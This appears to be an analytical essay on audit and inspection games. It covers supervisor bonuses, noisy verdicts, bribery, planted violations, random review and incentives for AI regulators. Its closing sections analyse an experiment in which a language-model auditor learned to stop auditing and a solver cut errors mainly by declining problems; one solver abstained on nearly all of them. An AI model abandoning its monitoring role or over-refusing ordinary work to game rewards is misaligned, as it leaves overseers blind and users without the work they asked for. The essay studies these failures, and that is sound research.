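In the model of Agarwal and colleagues, the supervisor earns its bonus whenever the verdict is adverse, whether or not the verdict is right. With random audits, the share of audits that end in an adverse verdict is 0.86 − 0.72*h*, where *h* is now the rate of intended honesty. The supervisor's margin for auditing is therefore

5(0.86 − 0.72*h*) − 1 = 3.3 − 3.6*h*

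In the mixed equilibrium this is zero, so intended honesty rises from 80% to about 92%. The supervisor still needs an adverse verdict in one audit out of five to break even. Cheats used to account for all of those verdicts, but nearly two thirds now come from well-meaning agents, through their own mistakes and the judge's, so audits remain worthwhile with far fewer cheats.

Counting accidents, 87.5% of answers are good, which is still better than 80%. But the improvement leaves agents worse off. Both the honest and the dishonest now lose an average of 0.58 per encounter, where they used to break even.

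The three errors have very different effects when they occur separately.

| Errors in the running example | Deterrence threshold | Intended honesty | Honest agent's average loss | Bonus above which auditing honest agents pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 80% | 0 | none |
| 10% missed detections | 33% | 78% | 0 | none |
| 10% false accusations | 33% | 89% | 0.33 | 10 |
| 5% honest error | 33% | 83% | 0.17 | 20 |
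| All three | 42% | 92% | 0.58 | 7.1 |

Each type of error on its own weakens deterrence by the same amount, but the effects on honesty differ. Missed detections make agents slightly less honest, because it takes more cheating for the supervisor to catch the same number of cheats. False accusations make agents more honest. If the only errors are honest agents' own mistakes, intended honesty rises to 83%, but the share of good answers stays at 80%, because a perfect judge condemns only bad answers.

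The gain in honesty also depends on the bonus. When the bonus is 2, intended honesty is 50% with or without the three errors, and when it is 1.5, the errors reduce intended honesty from 33% to 27%. At 1.5, the supervisor needs most of its audits to end in an adverse verdict, so missed cheats matter more than honest agents wrongly found to have cheated. Below a bonus of about 1.16, the supervisor would lose money by auditing even if everybody cheated, so it never audits.

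### Honesty that the honest pay for

Without errors, certain honesty was impossible as long as cheating paid and empty audits cost money. With errors, 14% of the audits of an honest agent end in an adverse verdict. If the bonus is above 1/0.14, or about 7.1, those verdicts alone cover the cost of auditing. The supervisor then audits every time, and the agent, facing a certain audit, always intends to be honest. If there is also an empty-audit charge *w*, the condition is

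0.14*b* > *c* + 0.86*w*

Agarwal and colleagues call this equilibrium undesirable because audits may be costly. A worse problem is that the agent is penalised even though nobody cheats. It incurs a penalty of 10 in 14% of encounters, an average loss of 1.4 per encounter. About two thirds of the adverse verdicts are false accusations, and the rest are for innocent mistakes. An agent free to leave would do so unless the work was worth at least 1.4 per encounter to it.

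When the supervisor audits every time, doubling the penalty doubles the honest agent's average loss from mistaken audits. In the mixed equilibrium, the supervisor audits less as the penalty rises, so the average loss stays at 0.58 for any penalty large enough to deter dishonesty.

A supervisor that profits from verdicts also has a reason to let the judge become careless. Suppose the bonus stays at 5 and the false-accusation rate doubles to 20%. An audit of an honest agent now ends in an adverse verdict 23.5% of the time and earns the supervisor 0.175 after costs. The supervisor previously broke even and now profits from auditing honest people. At this rate agents still stay honest, with an average loss of 2.35. Once the false-accusation rate passes about 57%, cheating leaves them better off than honesty, even with constant audits.

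The empty-audit charge does nothing to prevent this. Agarwal and colleagues describe it as the cost of a false positive, but in their formula for noisy audits, the supervisor pays it when the audit clears the agent. A supervisor whose audit wrongly condemns an agent avoids the charge and collects the bonus.

### Paying only for true catches

Suppose instead that the supervisor earns its 5 only when the judge condemns an answer that really is bad. This is also the right calculation when the bonus stands for harm averted, since a false accusation averts none. An audit of a well-meaning agent now succeeds only if the agent has made a mistake and the judge notices it, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%. The margin becomes

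4.5(0.95 − 0.9*h*) − 1

Intended honesty falls back to about 81%, and about 78% of answers are good. Constant audits of honest agents are worthwhile for the supervisor only if the bonus exceeds 1/0.045, or about 22, which is three times the earlier figure. Honesty with constant audits can still be an equilibrium, but the supervisor's income now comes from finding real errors. This arrangement might make sense for checking aircraft parts, provided that the penalty for an innocent mistake is bearable.

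If the supervisor earns the bonus only for catching agents who meant to cheat, the impossibility result fully applies again. No bonus is large enough to make auditing worthwhile when agents are certain to be honest. With a bonus of 5, intended honesty is about 77%.

Both schemes require somebody to know the truth. Agarwal and colleagues point out that where nobody can observe whether an answer is correct, rewards can depend only on the auditor's flag and the judge's verdict. Appeals partly remedy this. Suppose they overturn four in five false accusations and leave correct verdicts alone, and a successful appeal cancels both the penalty and the bonus. The effective false-accusation rate then falls from 10% to 2%, the deterrence threshold falls to 38%, and an honest agent's average loss falls from 0.58 to 0.24.

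But intended honesty also falls, from 92% to 83%, because the supervisor can no longer earn bonuses from false accusations. This drop doesn't justify allowing false accusations, since a principal who introduces appeals and raises the bonus to 10 gets an honesty rate of 95%. The supervisor breaks even in the mixed equilibrium, so the average bonus paid per encounter equals the audit rate times the audit cost, which falls from 0.42 to 0.38. The principal therefore pays less for more honesty, at least if the appeals themselves are cheap.

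### Inspection as a statistical test

So far the judge's accuracy has been fixed. In practice, a supervisor often decides how strong the evidence must be before it accuses anyone. Requiring stronger evidence reduces false accusations but increases missed detections. Arms-control theorists studied this trade-off long before anyone applied the game to language models.

*Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) analyses inspections of plants that handle dangerous material, such as nuclear fuel. The inspector takes the opening stock, adds the net inflow and subtracts the closing stock. If nothing has been diverted, the result should be zero apart from measurement errors. If the operator has diverted some material, the result is larger on average. The inspector raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more diversions but also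 causes more false alarms.

An audit that can make mistakes is a hypothesis test, with legal behaviour as the null hypothesis. In his foreword to *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020), Akira Okada calls a false alarm an error of the first kind and a missed violation an error of the second kind. Statisticians usually set the false-alarm rate by convention, often at 5%. In the inspection game, the rate has to come from the payoffs, because the operator reacts to the test.

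The operator can also choose how to hide a violation, which is why Avenhaus and colleagues, in their 2002 survey, describe inspection as an extension of hypothesis testing. Over several periods, an operator may take everything at once or a little at a time. Avenhaus and Zamir split the problem in two. For any given false-alarm rate, the inspector chooses a test to maximise the detection rate and the operator chooses a diversion plan to minimise it, which is a zero-sum game. When measurement errors are normally distributed, the best test adds up the differences from all periods and ignores the intermediate stocks. With two periods and equally precise measurements, the operator's best plan is to take half in each.

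The remaining game determines the false-alarm rate and the probability of a violation. It isn't zero-sum because, as *Inspector Leadership* points out, both sides want to avoid false alarms. Avenhaus and Zamir prove that both probabilities have unique equilibrium values, and that the operator violates with a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

### What better evidence does

The running example fits this game if an alarm leads to a full investigation that costs the inspector 1 and always finds the truth. A violation still brings the operator 3, and being caught still costs 10. Let a false alarm cost an honest operator 1 in disruption. The operator is then indifferent when

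10 × detection rate − false-alarm rate = 3

For the inspector, investigating a reading exactly at the threshold must break even. An investigation loses 1 if the operator is honest and gains a net 4 if it isn't, so the probability of a violation, given that reading, must be 20%. In the basic audit game, the supervisor has no evidence before it audits, so 20% must be the overall rate of dishonesty. With evidence, the 20% applies only to readings at the threshold, and the overall rate can be much lower.

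How much lower depends on the quality of the measurements. The first column of the table shows how far a violation shifts the average reading, in standard deviations of the measurement error.

| Shift | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Rate of violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 20% |
| 1 | 6.6% | 31% | 8.4% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 30% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 30% | 0.06% |

When the shift is zero, the readings are useless and the inspector investigates at random, which is the mixed equilibrium of the basic game. Avenhaus and Zamir note this special case. Better instruments hardly change the detection rate, which the operator's payoffs fix at about 30%, but they nearly eliminate both false alarms and violations.

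This is the opposite of what happened with appeals, where greater accuracy made agents less honest. The results differ because a false accusation earns the supervisor a bonus in Agarwal and colleagues' model but reduces the inspector's payoff in Avenhaus and Zamir's.

Informative tests also weaken the penalty paradox. If the penalty doubles to 20 and the shift is 2, the inspector needs to detect only 15% of violations, so it can raise alarms only for more extreme readings. Because these readings are stronger evidence of a violation, violations must be rarer for the inspector to be undecided about raising an alarm at a borderline reading. The violation rate therefore falls from 1.2% to 0.4%. Tsebelis's result thus also depends on the inspector having no evidence before it decides whether to audit.

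The inspector's own payoffs also affect the operator's behaviour. Avenhaus and Zamir computed equilibria for a two-period version in which the operator can abandon a diversion halfway. When raising an alarm, even a justified one, hurts the inspector more, the operator takes advantage of the inspector's reluctance and commits more violations, but the false-alarm and detection rates barely change.

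### Deterrence by an announced test

For an inspector who commits to an announced test, Avenhaus and Okada derive the false-alarm rate from the same indifference condition as above. The test therefore has the same error rates as the equilibrium test without commitment, and only the operator's behaviour changes. With a shift of 2, the inspector's average loss falls from about 0.05 per encounter to 0.006, and all of the remaining loss comes from false alarms.

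A slightly higher audit rate removes the operator's indifference, and Avenhaus and Zamir note that a slightly stricter test does the same. In the example, lowering the alarm threshold from 2.52 to 2.5 standard deviations raises the detection rate from 30.1% to 30.9% and the false alarm rate from 0.58% to 0.62%.

A conventional false-alarm rate of 5% would do badly by comparison. With a shift of 2 standard deviations, the inspector would detect 64% of violations, more than twice what deterrence needs, and falsely accuse nearly nine times as many honest operators as necessary. With a shift of half a standard deviation, the inspector would detect only 13% of violations and deter nobody. Deterrence with such imprecise instruments requires a false-alarm rate of about 16%, and an inspector may reasonably decide to spend the money on better instruments instead.

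These calculations assume that the timing of the alarm doesn't matter. In that case, Avenhaus and Okada argue, the inspector need not raise one before the last reading, since waiting does no harm and brings more information. But the safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty aim to deter diversion "by the risk of early detection", as Avenhaus and Krieger quote them. For monitoring without a fixed end, Avenhaus and Okada show that the two error rates can be replaced by the average time until a false alarm when the operator is honest, which should be long, and the average time until an alarm when the operator is dishonest, which should be short.

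## What keeps the supervisor auditing an honest agent?

The supervisor in the running example breaks even on audits at 80% honesty, and would lose 1 on every audit if agents were always honest. A principal who wants more than 80% honesty therefore has to change what the supervisor earns.

The basic game also leaves out the fact that the principal often cannot see whether an audit took place, or how careful it was, and has to rely on the supervisor's report. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, mentions airport inspectors who watch suitcases pass through an X-ray machine. Only the inspectors know whether they are studying the baggage or daydreaming. An inspector on a fixed salary has no reason to lie about what he sees, but he also has no reason to look at the baggage.

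### Paying more for a catch

A principal who does its own auditing cannot choose its detection bonus, which is simply the harm that a catch averts. If that harm is 5, the principal loses 1 per encounter, as in the equilibrium without commitment. Suppose it instead hires a supervisor who bears none of the harm, and pays it 10 per catch. Dishonesty falls to 10%. The bonuses then cost the principal 0.3 per encounter on average and undetected cheating costs it 0.35, a total of 0.65. With a bonus of 50 the total is 0.37, close to the 0.3 that the principal would lose if it could commit to an audit rate. (This assumes that the supervisor cannot itself commit, since one who earns bonuses would then prefer a rate at which everybody cheats.)

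Strausz (1997), in *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship*, finds a similar advantage in a model where the principal and a hired supervisor are equally good at monitoring a worker. Neither can commit to monitoring, and whoever monitors sees the result privately. Delegation is profitable because it lets the principal regulate incentives better and commit to a broader range of wage structures.

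Rahman explains that an owner who monitors in person has trouble keeping such commitments because, once the worker has made the effort, confirming it would only oblige the owner to pay him. This counts against Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz's well-known 1972 proposal that the monitor should own the firm's profits.

A larger bonus never brings honesty to 100%, as the impossibility proof showed. It also increases what is at stake in bribery and false accusation, two kinds of misconduct that the basic game leaves out.

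### Bribes and invented catches

When the supervisor reports cheating, the agent loses 10 and the supervisor gains 5, so any bribe between 5 and 10 leaves both better off than a report would. If they settle on 7.5, the supervisor gains 7.5 from each catch and the agent loses 7.5, which leads to an honesty rate of 87% and an audit rate of 40%. Agents cheat less than they would under an incorruptible supervisor, because a corrupt one gains more from catching them.

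A deal made in advance does more damage. If the agent pays the supervisor 2 per round not to audit, it can cheat every time and keep 1 per round, whereas both players earn 0 on average in the mixed equilibrium. In a single encounter, the supervisor would take the money and audit anyway, because auditing a certain cheat earns it 4. In a lasting relationship, doing so would end the bribes, so the supervisor keeps the deal if it values the next round at least two thirds as much as the present one. A bonus of 10 raises that threshold to 82%, so larger bonuses make such deals harder to sustain but not impossible.

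Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed in 1974 that society should reward enforcers well enough to make corruption irrational. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as replacing the search for ethical enforcers with a calculation. In the running example, a bonus of 10 equals the penalty, so once the supervisor catches the agent, no bribe would benefit both. The principal then has to raise the bonus whenever it raises the penalty.

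The same bonus makes false accusations more profitable. A supervisor who can forge evidence at no risk earns the bonus of 10 by accusing anyone. Honest agents lose as much as dishonest ones when accused, so every agent cheats. If one forgery in ten is discovered, the punishment for forging has to exceed nine times the bonus, so it must be above 45 for a bonus of 5 and above 90 for a bonus of 10.

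How well a bonus works therefore depends on the kind of evidence that supports a catch. *Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships* (Kessler, 2000) shows that a principal can still reach the best possible outcome with a colluding supervisor who can hide evidence but not forge it, if monitoring is precise enough. This result covers evidence such as a fingerprint or a failed software test, but not an inspector's unsupported word.

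Agents can also silence supervisors with threats. Chassang and Padró i Miquel study principals who rely on an informed monitor when the misbehaving agent can credibly threaten to retaliate. If retaliation would lower the supervisor's payoff by 6, a bonus of 5 is too small to make it report.

The principal may even undo its own precautions against collusion. According to *Collusion and Renegotiation in a Principal-Supervisor-Agent Relationship* (1995), the best contract that rules out collusion is inefficient after the fact, so the parties can gain by renegotiating it. If they can renegotiate, the best contract is sometimes one that leads to collusion.

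### Paying for clean reports

The principal can subsidise audits that find nothing instead of paying more for catches. In the basic game, a subsidy above the audit cost of 1 makes complete honesty a strict equilibrium, assuming the supervisor actually carries out the audits.

Suppose the supervisor can also do a careless audit, which costs 0.1 and never finds anything. The supervisor still signs the form and collects the subsidy *s*. When the agent is honest, a careful audit earns *s* − 1 and a careless one earns *s* − 0.1, so the careless audit is better however large the subsidy. The supervisor audits carefully only if the agent cheats often enough to make up the difference of 0.9. A careful audit that finds cheating earns 5 before costs but forfeits the subsidy, so the equilibrium rate of dishonesty is 0.9/(5 − *s*) once the subsidy covers the cost of a careless audit.

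| Subsidy for a clean report | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty | 20% | 18% | 20% | 23% | 30% | 90% |
| Supervisor's average income | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.9 |

A subsidy of 2 from the principal, which produced complete honesty when all audits were careful, now raises dishonesty from 20% to 30%. Only a tiny subsidy helps. A subsidy therefore suits audits that leave proof that the work was done, such as a laboratory analysis or a physical count with a second person present.

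This problem extends beyond the example. If agents are always honest and make no mistakes, a supervisor who checks every case and one who checks none can submit the same clean reports. No payment that depends only on those reports can reward the careful supervisor more than the careless one. To get complete honesty, the principal needs some other way to tell the two supervisors apart.

### Planting violations

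A principal can give the supervisor a reason to keep auditing by secretly planting violations in some cases. The supervisor cannot distinguish these cases from ordinary ones and earns its usual bonus for finding a planted violation. In the running example, if a share *q* of cases are plants and all real agents are honest, an audit earns 5*q* − 1 on average. Auditing is profitable when *q* exceeds *c*/*b*, which is 20% here. With a bonus of 50, the threshold falls to 2%.

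If there are fewer plants, real cheats make up the shortfall. The supervisor is indifferent when the total share of violations is 20%:

*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *h*) = *c*/*b*

Here *h* is the honesty rate among real agents. Out of every thousand cases, the equilibrium has the following numbers.

| Planted violations | Real violations | Dishonesty among real agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 20% |
| 50 | 150 | 15.8% |
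| 100 | 100 | 11.1% |
| 150 | 50 | 5.9% |
| 200 | 0 | 0% |

Each violation the principal plants replaces one real violation. The mixed equilibrium needs 200 violations per thousand cases to keep the supervisor auditing, and it makes no difference to the supervisor whether an agent committed them or the principal planted them. The bonus must be a payment, though, because a supervisor whose only reward is averting harm gains nothing from finding a planted violation, which does no harm.

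Once plants exceed 20%, the supervisor audits every case, and the principal pays at least 1 per case in bonuses. A larger bonus reduces the number of plants needed, but not this minimum, because the supervisor still has to recover its costs.

The principal can save more by choosing which cases the supervisor audits. To deter a thousand real agents, it needs about 310 audits. Adding 78 plants to those makes them just over 20% of the audited cases, and the bonuses, at 5 each, cost 390. With a bonus of 50, 7 plants are enough and the bonuses cost 350. Either way, the principal spends less than 0.4 per real case, not counting the cost of making the plants. But the principal must now keep the promise to continue auditing, and it is also tempted to save money by ordering fewer audits.

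### Ann, Bob and the till

Rahman uses the same idea to solve a harder problem, in which the supervisor's report is the only evidence. Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If she pays him a bonus for each mismatch or for each match, he reports whichever earns the bonus without counting.

In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till herself on some nights. She pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch on those nights and no mismatch on the others. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage. This makes it unprofitable to skip the count or invent a mismatch, whereas a simple bonus for catches punishes neither.

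The wage has to be high if plants are rare. Suppose Ann takes money one night in ten and counting costs Bob 1. If Bob always reports a match, he earns his wage on nine nights out of ten without counting. Counting every night would earn him one more wage every ten nights and cost him 10, so it is worthwhile only if the wage exceeds 10.

In Rahman's formal version, the payment is larger for the rarer answer. An owner employs a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson. The owner usually tells Friday to work but occasionally tells him in secret to shirk. Robinson earns a payment only if his report matches the owner's instruction. If the owner orders shirking 10% of the time, Robinson earns 1.11 for correctly reporting work and 10 for correctly reporting shirking. If he monitors, he earns 2 on average, minus 1 for the effort. If he rests, he earns 1 on average whichever answer he gives. He nets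 1 either way, so slightly higher payments make him strictly prefer to monitor.

Real theft weakens Bob's incentive to report honestly. If a waiter robs the till on a night when Ann has taken nothing, Bob loses his wage by truthfully reporting a mismatch. If either answer can earn him the same wage, he will still tell the truth as long as a mismatch is more likely to be Ann's doing than a thief's. But if Ann takes money on 10% of nights and waiters steal on 20% of the others, she causes only 36% of mismatches, so Bob does better to report a match. Scaling the payments as in Robinson's contract avoids this, because Bob then earns nine times as much for correctly reporting a mismatch as for correctly reporting a match.

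In Rahman's model, it is still impossible for everyone to be honest all the time. If Friday always worked, Robinson would never monitor, and Friday would then shirk. The owner can get arbitrarily close to complete honesty by ordering Friday to shirk less often, but the payment to Robinson for detecting it grows without limit. An owner who can pay at most 100 for a correct report has to order shirking about 1% of the time. Rahman suggests that a harmless action could replace shirking, such as Friday changing the colour of his socks, as long as Robinson can discover it only by looking.

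Organisations already use such arrangements. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of bombs onto inspectors' screens and smuggles weapons through checkpoints. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether they handed in the full amount. Shops hire mystery shoppers. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, mixes images of known quality into those its workers assess.

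Plants stop working when the supervisor learns to recognise them. Suppose 25% of cases are plants, more than the 20% needed, but the supervisor can immediately spot half of them. The other half make up only 14% of the cases it is unsure about, so 6.7% of real agents cheat in equilibrium. A planted violation must therefore resemble the real ones in every respect the supervisor can easily check.

The agent may also reveal the secret. Rahman acknowledges that his contract is vulnerable to collusion, because Friday could tell Robinson what the owner had ordered. Under a different payment scheme, Friday has no motive to volunteer the information, but Robinson can still buy it if Friday is the only worker. Rahman says a contract can prevent this too if there is a second worker. Planted cases that involve no real agent, such as an invented tax return, avoid the problem as long as the people who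 write them keep quiet.

### Random review of passed work

A principal can recheck some of the cases the supervisor cleared, rather than plant violations. In the screening protocol of Agarwal and colleagues, the judge reviews every answer the auditor flags, and each unflagged answer with probability *ρ*. The random draw happens after the auditor has decided whether to flag the answer, and neither model sees the result before acting.

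Each judged answer is a correct flag, a wrong flag, a correct pass or a miss (an incorrect pass). Agarwal and colleagues argue that exposed misses make the protocol work, because both the solver and the auditor can lose from them. When misses are exposed, an auditor can no longer hide errors from the principal by never flagging anything.

Let *m* be the share of bad answers that reach the judge and *n* the share of good ones. With detection rate *d*, false-accusation rate *f* and honest error *e*, the protocol deters cheating when

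(1 − 2*e*)(*dm* − *fn*)*P* > *g*

If the judge is perfect and honest agents make no mistakes, this becomes 10*m* > 3 in the running example, so more than 30% of bad answers have to reach the judge. Random review at 5% guarantees only that *m* is at least 5%, so cheating still earns the agent 2.5 on average if the auditor flags nothing. The auditor has to flag at least 26% of bad answers to bring *m* up to the threshold. A review rate above 30% would deter cheating without any flags, but only by having the judge do the auditor's work.

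A review rate above zero is therefore not enough to guarantee deterrence, and an auditor that flags the wrong answers can still undo it. Agarwal and colleagues add that the judge's accuracy and the mix of answers it sees can drift as the models learn.

Whether review keeps the supervisor auditing depends on the fine for a dishonest case it is found to have missed. Suppose the fine is 100 and 5% of cases are reviewed. A supervisor who doesn't audit a dishonest case then loses 5 on average and also misses the bonus of 5. Its incentive to audit is the same as with a bonus of 10, so dishonesty falls from 20% to 10%. But if agents are always honest, the supervisor has no reason to audit, because review will never find a dishonest case it missed. Review with fines can therefore replace a larger bonus, but unlike planting, it cannot bring honesty to 100%.

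Review has an advantage over a larger bonus when the supervisor might take bribes. A supervisor that hides a violation it has caught gives up 5 and has a 5% chance of losing 100, so it needs a bribe of at least 10. The judge may still catch the agent after it has paid, so the agent would pay at most 9.5, and no bribe would be acceptable to both. Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarree studied a similar remedy in 1993, in which an external auditor keeps the internal one independent.

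The review results also need to be weighted to estimate how many answers are bad. Suppose the auditor flags 100 of 1,000 answers and the judge finds 80 of them bad. The judge then reviews 45 of the 900 unflagged answers and finds 9 bad. Of the 145 judged answers, 61% are bad, but that percentage is a poor guide to the other 855 because the judge reviews every flagged answer and few others. Each reviewed unflagged answer represents 20 unflagged answers, so the better estimate is 80 + 9 × 20 = 260 bad answers, or 26%. Agarwal and colleagues recommend this kind of weighting but warn that a low review rate makes the estimate erratic. In this example, finding one more bad answer among the 45 would raise the estimate by two percentage points.

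### Paying regulators unless they miss something

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two ways of paying supervisors in a proposed market for AI regulation. The government would license private regulators, and every AI company would have to hire one. A "bounty incentive" pays a regulator for each unsafe company it catches. A "vigilant incentive" pays every regulator, but the government takes the money back from any that fails to catch unsafe behaviour.

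In the main example, a good regulator invests 1 in detection and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time. A poor regulator invests nothing and catches nobody. The companies see which kind they face before choosing whether to develop AI safely. The table gives the regulator's payoffs when the incentive payment is 1.2.

| | Bounty, good regulator | Bounty, poor regulator | Vigilant, good regulator | Vigilant, poor regulator |
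|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies are always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Companies are always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Companies are safe only under a good regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most, because it describes companies that a good regulator can deter. Under a bounty, a good regulator finds nothing to catch and loses its investment. A larger bounty would not help, because it would never collect it. Under the vigilant incentive, the good regulator keeps its payment and the poor one loses it. More precisely, the payment has to exceed

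(cost of the investment) / (1 − *p*²)

where *p* is a poor regulator's chance of catching an unsafe company. At *p* = 0 the payment only has to exceed 1, and at *p* = 0.5 it has to exceed 1.33. (The square presumably arises because companies compete in pairs, and the regulator must catch both to keep its payment.)

Bounties do worse here than in the basic audit game, where a bonus of 5 produced 80% honesty. In that game, the agent cannot observe the supervisor's choice in advance, so it sometimes cheats and gets caught, and the supervisor keeps earning bonuses. Here, AI companies can see how good their regulator is and never break the rules under a good one, so good regulators earn no bounties.

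Bova and colleagues simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that imitate their more successful peers and rarely experiment. They focused on conditions where society would prefer safe development but unregulated companies would be reckless. With bounties, regulators learned not to invest, and the companies stayed unsafe. With vigilant incentives, many but not all regulators invested.

The first row of the table helps explain the exceptions. If companies behave safely whatever their regulator does, a poor regulator keeps the full 1.2 while a good one keeps only 0.2. Regulators then stop investing, and unsafe behaviour can return. The vigilant incentive therefore depends on companies that would misbehave as soon as their regulator's standards fell.

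The proposal also depends on the government being able to find violations that regulators miss. The payoffs in the table assume that it always does. If it finds only one missed violation in ten, a poor regulator usually keeps its payment, and the payment must exceed 10 instead of 1 to make the investment worthwhile. A good regulator would then make a profit of more than 9 per company, and the government might recover some of that through a licence fee. Bova and colleagues accept that the government would need a strong monitoring capacity of its own.

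### Choosing by what the principal can check

These remedies rely on different facts, so the choice among them depends mainly on what the principal can find out at a reasonable price.

| What the principal can verify | Suitable remedy | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| That a reported catch is genuine | Larger detection bonus | Some cheating must continue |
| That an audit was careful | Subsidy for clean audits | The supervisor audits everything |
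| The truth in a few cases it has arranged | Planted violations | Plants must stay secret and realistic |
| The truth in a random sample of passed cases | Random review with fines for misses | Complete honesty leaves nothing to expose |
| Most violations, but only afterwards | Payment withdrawn after a miss | Agents must see and respond to the supervisor's effort |

A tax authority can usually document the violations it catches and recheck a sample of closed files, so a moderate bonus with random review suits it. An airport cannot wait for real bombs to test its inspectors, and a missed bomb may be a catastrophe, but the airport can cheaply produce convincing images of bombs. A regulator of bridges or banks can hardly plant a violation, and failures come to light years later, if at all. Withdrawing a payment works there only if the regulator is still in business when a failure is discovered.

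If the principal can verify none of these facts, it could hire someone to supervise the supervisor, but the new reviewer would have the same reasons to save effort and take bribes. Spengler mentions corruption models in which bribery climbs the hierarchy this way. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, models a chain of guardians who monitor one another and have no ethical motives. In this model, if rewards and punishments are limited and neighbours in the chain can make corrupt deals, monitoring is impossible however long the chain is. Planted violations can shorten the chain because the principal already knows the correct report and does not have to pay anyone else to find it out.

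## What happens when language models are trained as agent and auditor?

All the remedies for a lax supervisor work by changing the supervisor's payoffs. For a language model, the counterpart to payoffs is the reward it receives in training, which makes some behaviours more likely and others less likely.

### What a reward does to a model

Agarwal and colleagues trained language models with group-relative policy optimisation. The model answers each problem eight times, and training makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and those with rewards below it less likely.

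Suppose that a correct program earns 1, a wrong program that the auditor exposes earns −1, and a refusal to answer earns 0.1. On a hard problem, a group might contain two correct programs, five exposed ones and one refusal. The average reward is about −0.36, which is below the 0.1 for refusing, so refusing becomes more likely on problems like this. On an easier problem with six correct programs, one exposed one and one refusal, the average is about 0.64, so refusing becomes less likely.

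Only differences in reward matter, as in the payoff tables, but a model in training can learn only from behaviour it tries. If all eight answers earn the same reward, training doesn't reinforce any of them over the others.

### A solver, an auditor and a controller

Agarwal and colleagues used two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model. One copy, the solver, receives a programming problem and either writes a program or abstains. The other, the auditor, sees the problem and the program. It either writes a single test that a correct program would pass and this one would fail, or abstains. The researchers check whether the program is correct by running the benchmark's own tests.

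The table gives the value of each outcome to the principal and the default rewards used in training.

| Outcome | Value to principal | Solver's reward | Auditor's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program, auditor abstains | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Correct program, auditor's test wrongly fails it | −0.3 | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong program, test exposes it | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Wrong program, test misses the error | −1 | 0.1 | −0.15 |
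| Wrong program, auditor abstains | −1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Solver abstains | 0.1 | 0.1 | none |

A malformed test costs the auditor 2.

A controller can replace the default reward table with any of seven variations, such as one that rewards abstaining more or one that penalises undetected errors. In each of the 80 training rounds, the controller picks a reward table, the solver trains for 75 steps, and then the auditor trains for 75 steps. The controller then measures the resulting value to the principal and updates its estimate for that table. It favours tables with good recent results, but adds random variation so that it keeps trying the others.

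On 200 problems held out from training, wrong programs fell from 61.9% of all samples to 28.6%. The share hardly changed in three baselines. It ended at 60.8% for a solver and auditor with simple rewards of 0 or 1, 59.8% for a pair with the default table throughout, and 62.2% for a solver trained without an auditor.

### Fewer answers, not better programs

Most of the improvement came from abstaining. When Agarwal and colleagues blocked the final solver from abstaining, it failed on 58% of the problems, little better than its initial failure rate, though the two rates are not strictly comparable. Based on these figures, the solver seems to have declined about a third of the problems and solved slightly more than a third.

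The model did choose well which problems to decline. When it was forced to answer the problems it would have declined, 86% of its answers were wrong. This selectivity is an achievement, because a model can easily reduce its errors by refusing everything. A solver trained alone, with a reward of 0.1 for each abstention, abstained 97.5% of the time and solved 1.5% of the problems.

The baselines' rewards gave them little incentive to abstain. With rewards of 0 or 1, a wrong program and an abstention both earned 0. Under the default table, an undetected wrong program and an abstention both earned 0.1, so an unaudited solver lost nothing by guessing. In several of the controller's other tables, abstaining earned more than an undetected error. Averaged over the 80 rounds, an abstention earned about 0.17 and an undetected error about 0.02.

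A fairer baseline would keep the rewards fixed at those averages. Without it, the experiment cannot separate the effect of changing the rewards from the effect of having better rewards on average. The controller also seems to have done little steering. It used each of the eight tables between 8 and 11 times, about as often as random choice would, and its final estimates of their value ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278.

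Other checks suggest that most of the gain came from the solver. The untrained pair's average value to the principal was −0.05 per problem. Replacing only the solver with its final version raised this to 0.18, replacing only the auditor raised it to 0.09, and replacing both raised it to 0.21. A run with an auditor less than half the solver's size still reached 0.17. The auditor may still have mattered during training, because its tests helped determine which guesses the solver was punished for.

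All these comparisons rest on one training run per variant, so none shows how much the results would vary by chance.

### The auditor that stopped auditing

The pair with the fixed default rewards seems to demonstrate the audit game directly. When measured after 46 rounds, the auditor was abstaining 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues explain that correct programs had become common, so the auditor had too little reason to keep looking.

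The held-out results fit that explanation poorly. About 60% of this solver's answers were still wrong at the end, and in the running example a supervisor facing so much dishonesty would audit every time. The solver may have done better on the training problems, where the auditor learned its behaviour, but a simpler explanation is that good tests are difficult to write and the default table sets a heavy penalty for bad ones.

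Suppose 60% of programs are wrong, one test in ten is malformed, and the auditor never fails a correct program. The auditor still has to expose the error in nearly half of the wrong programs to get as much reward as it would by abstaining. A 7B model may be unable to do this. If so, the pair ended in the cell of the map where no audit is worthwhile, and the collapse did not happen because honest agents made audits pointless.

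Learning in groups of eight also makes such a collapse hard to reverse. An auditor that abstains 99.7% of the time writes no test in about 98% of its groups. Even if writing tests became rewarding again, training would rarely have a test to reinforce. Agarwal and colleagues' result is therefore closer to the extinct behaviours in models of imitation than to a mixed equilibrium.

### New problems and a dependable judge

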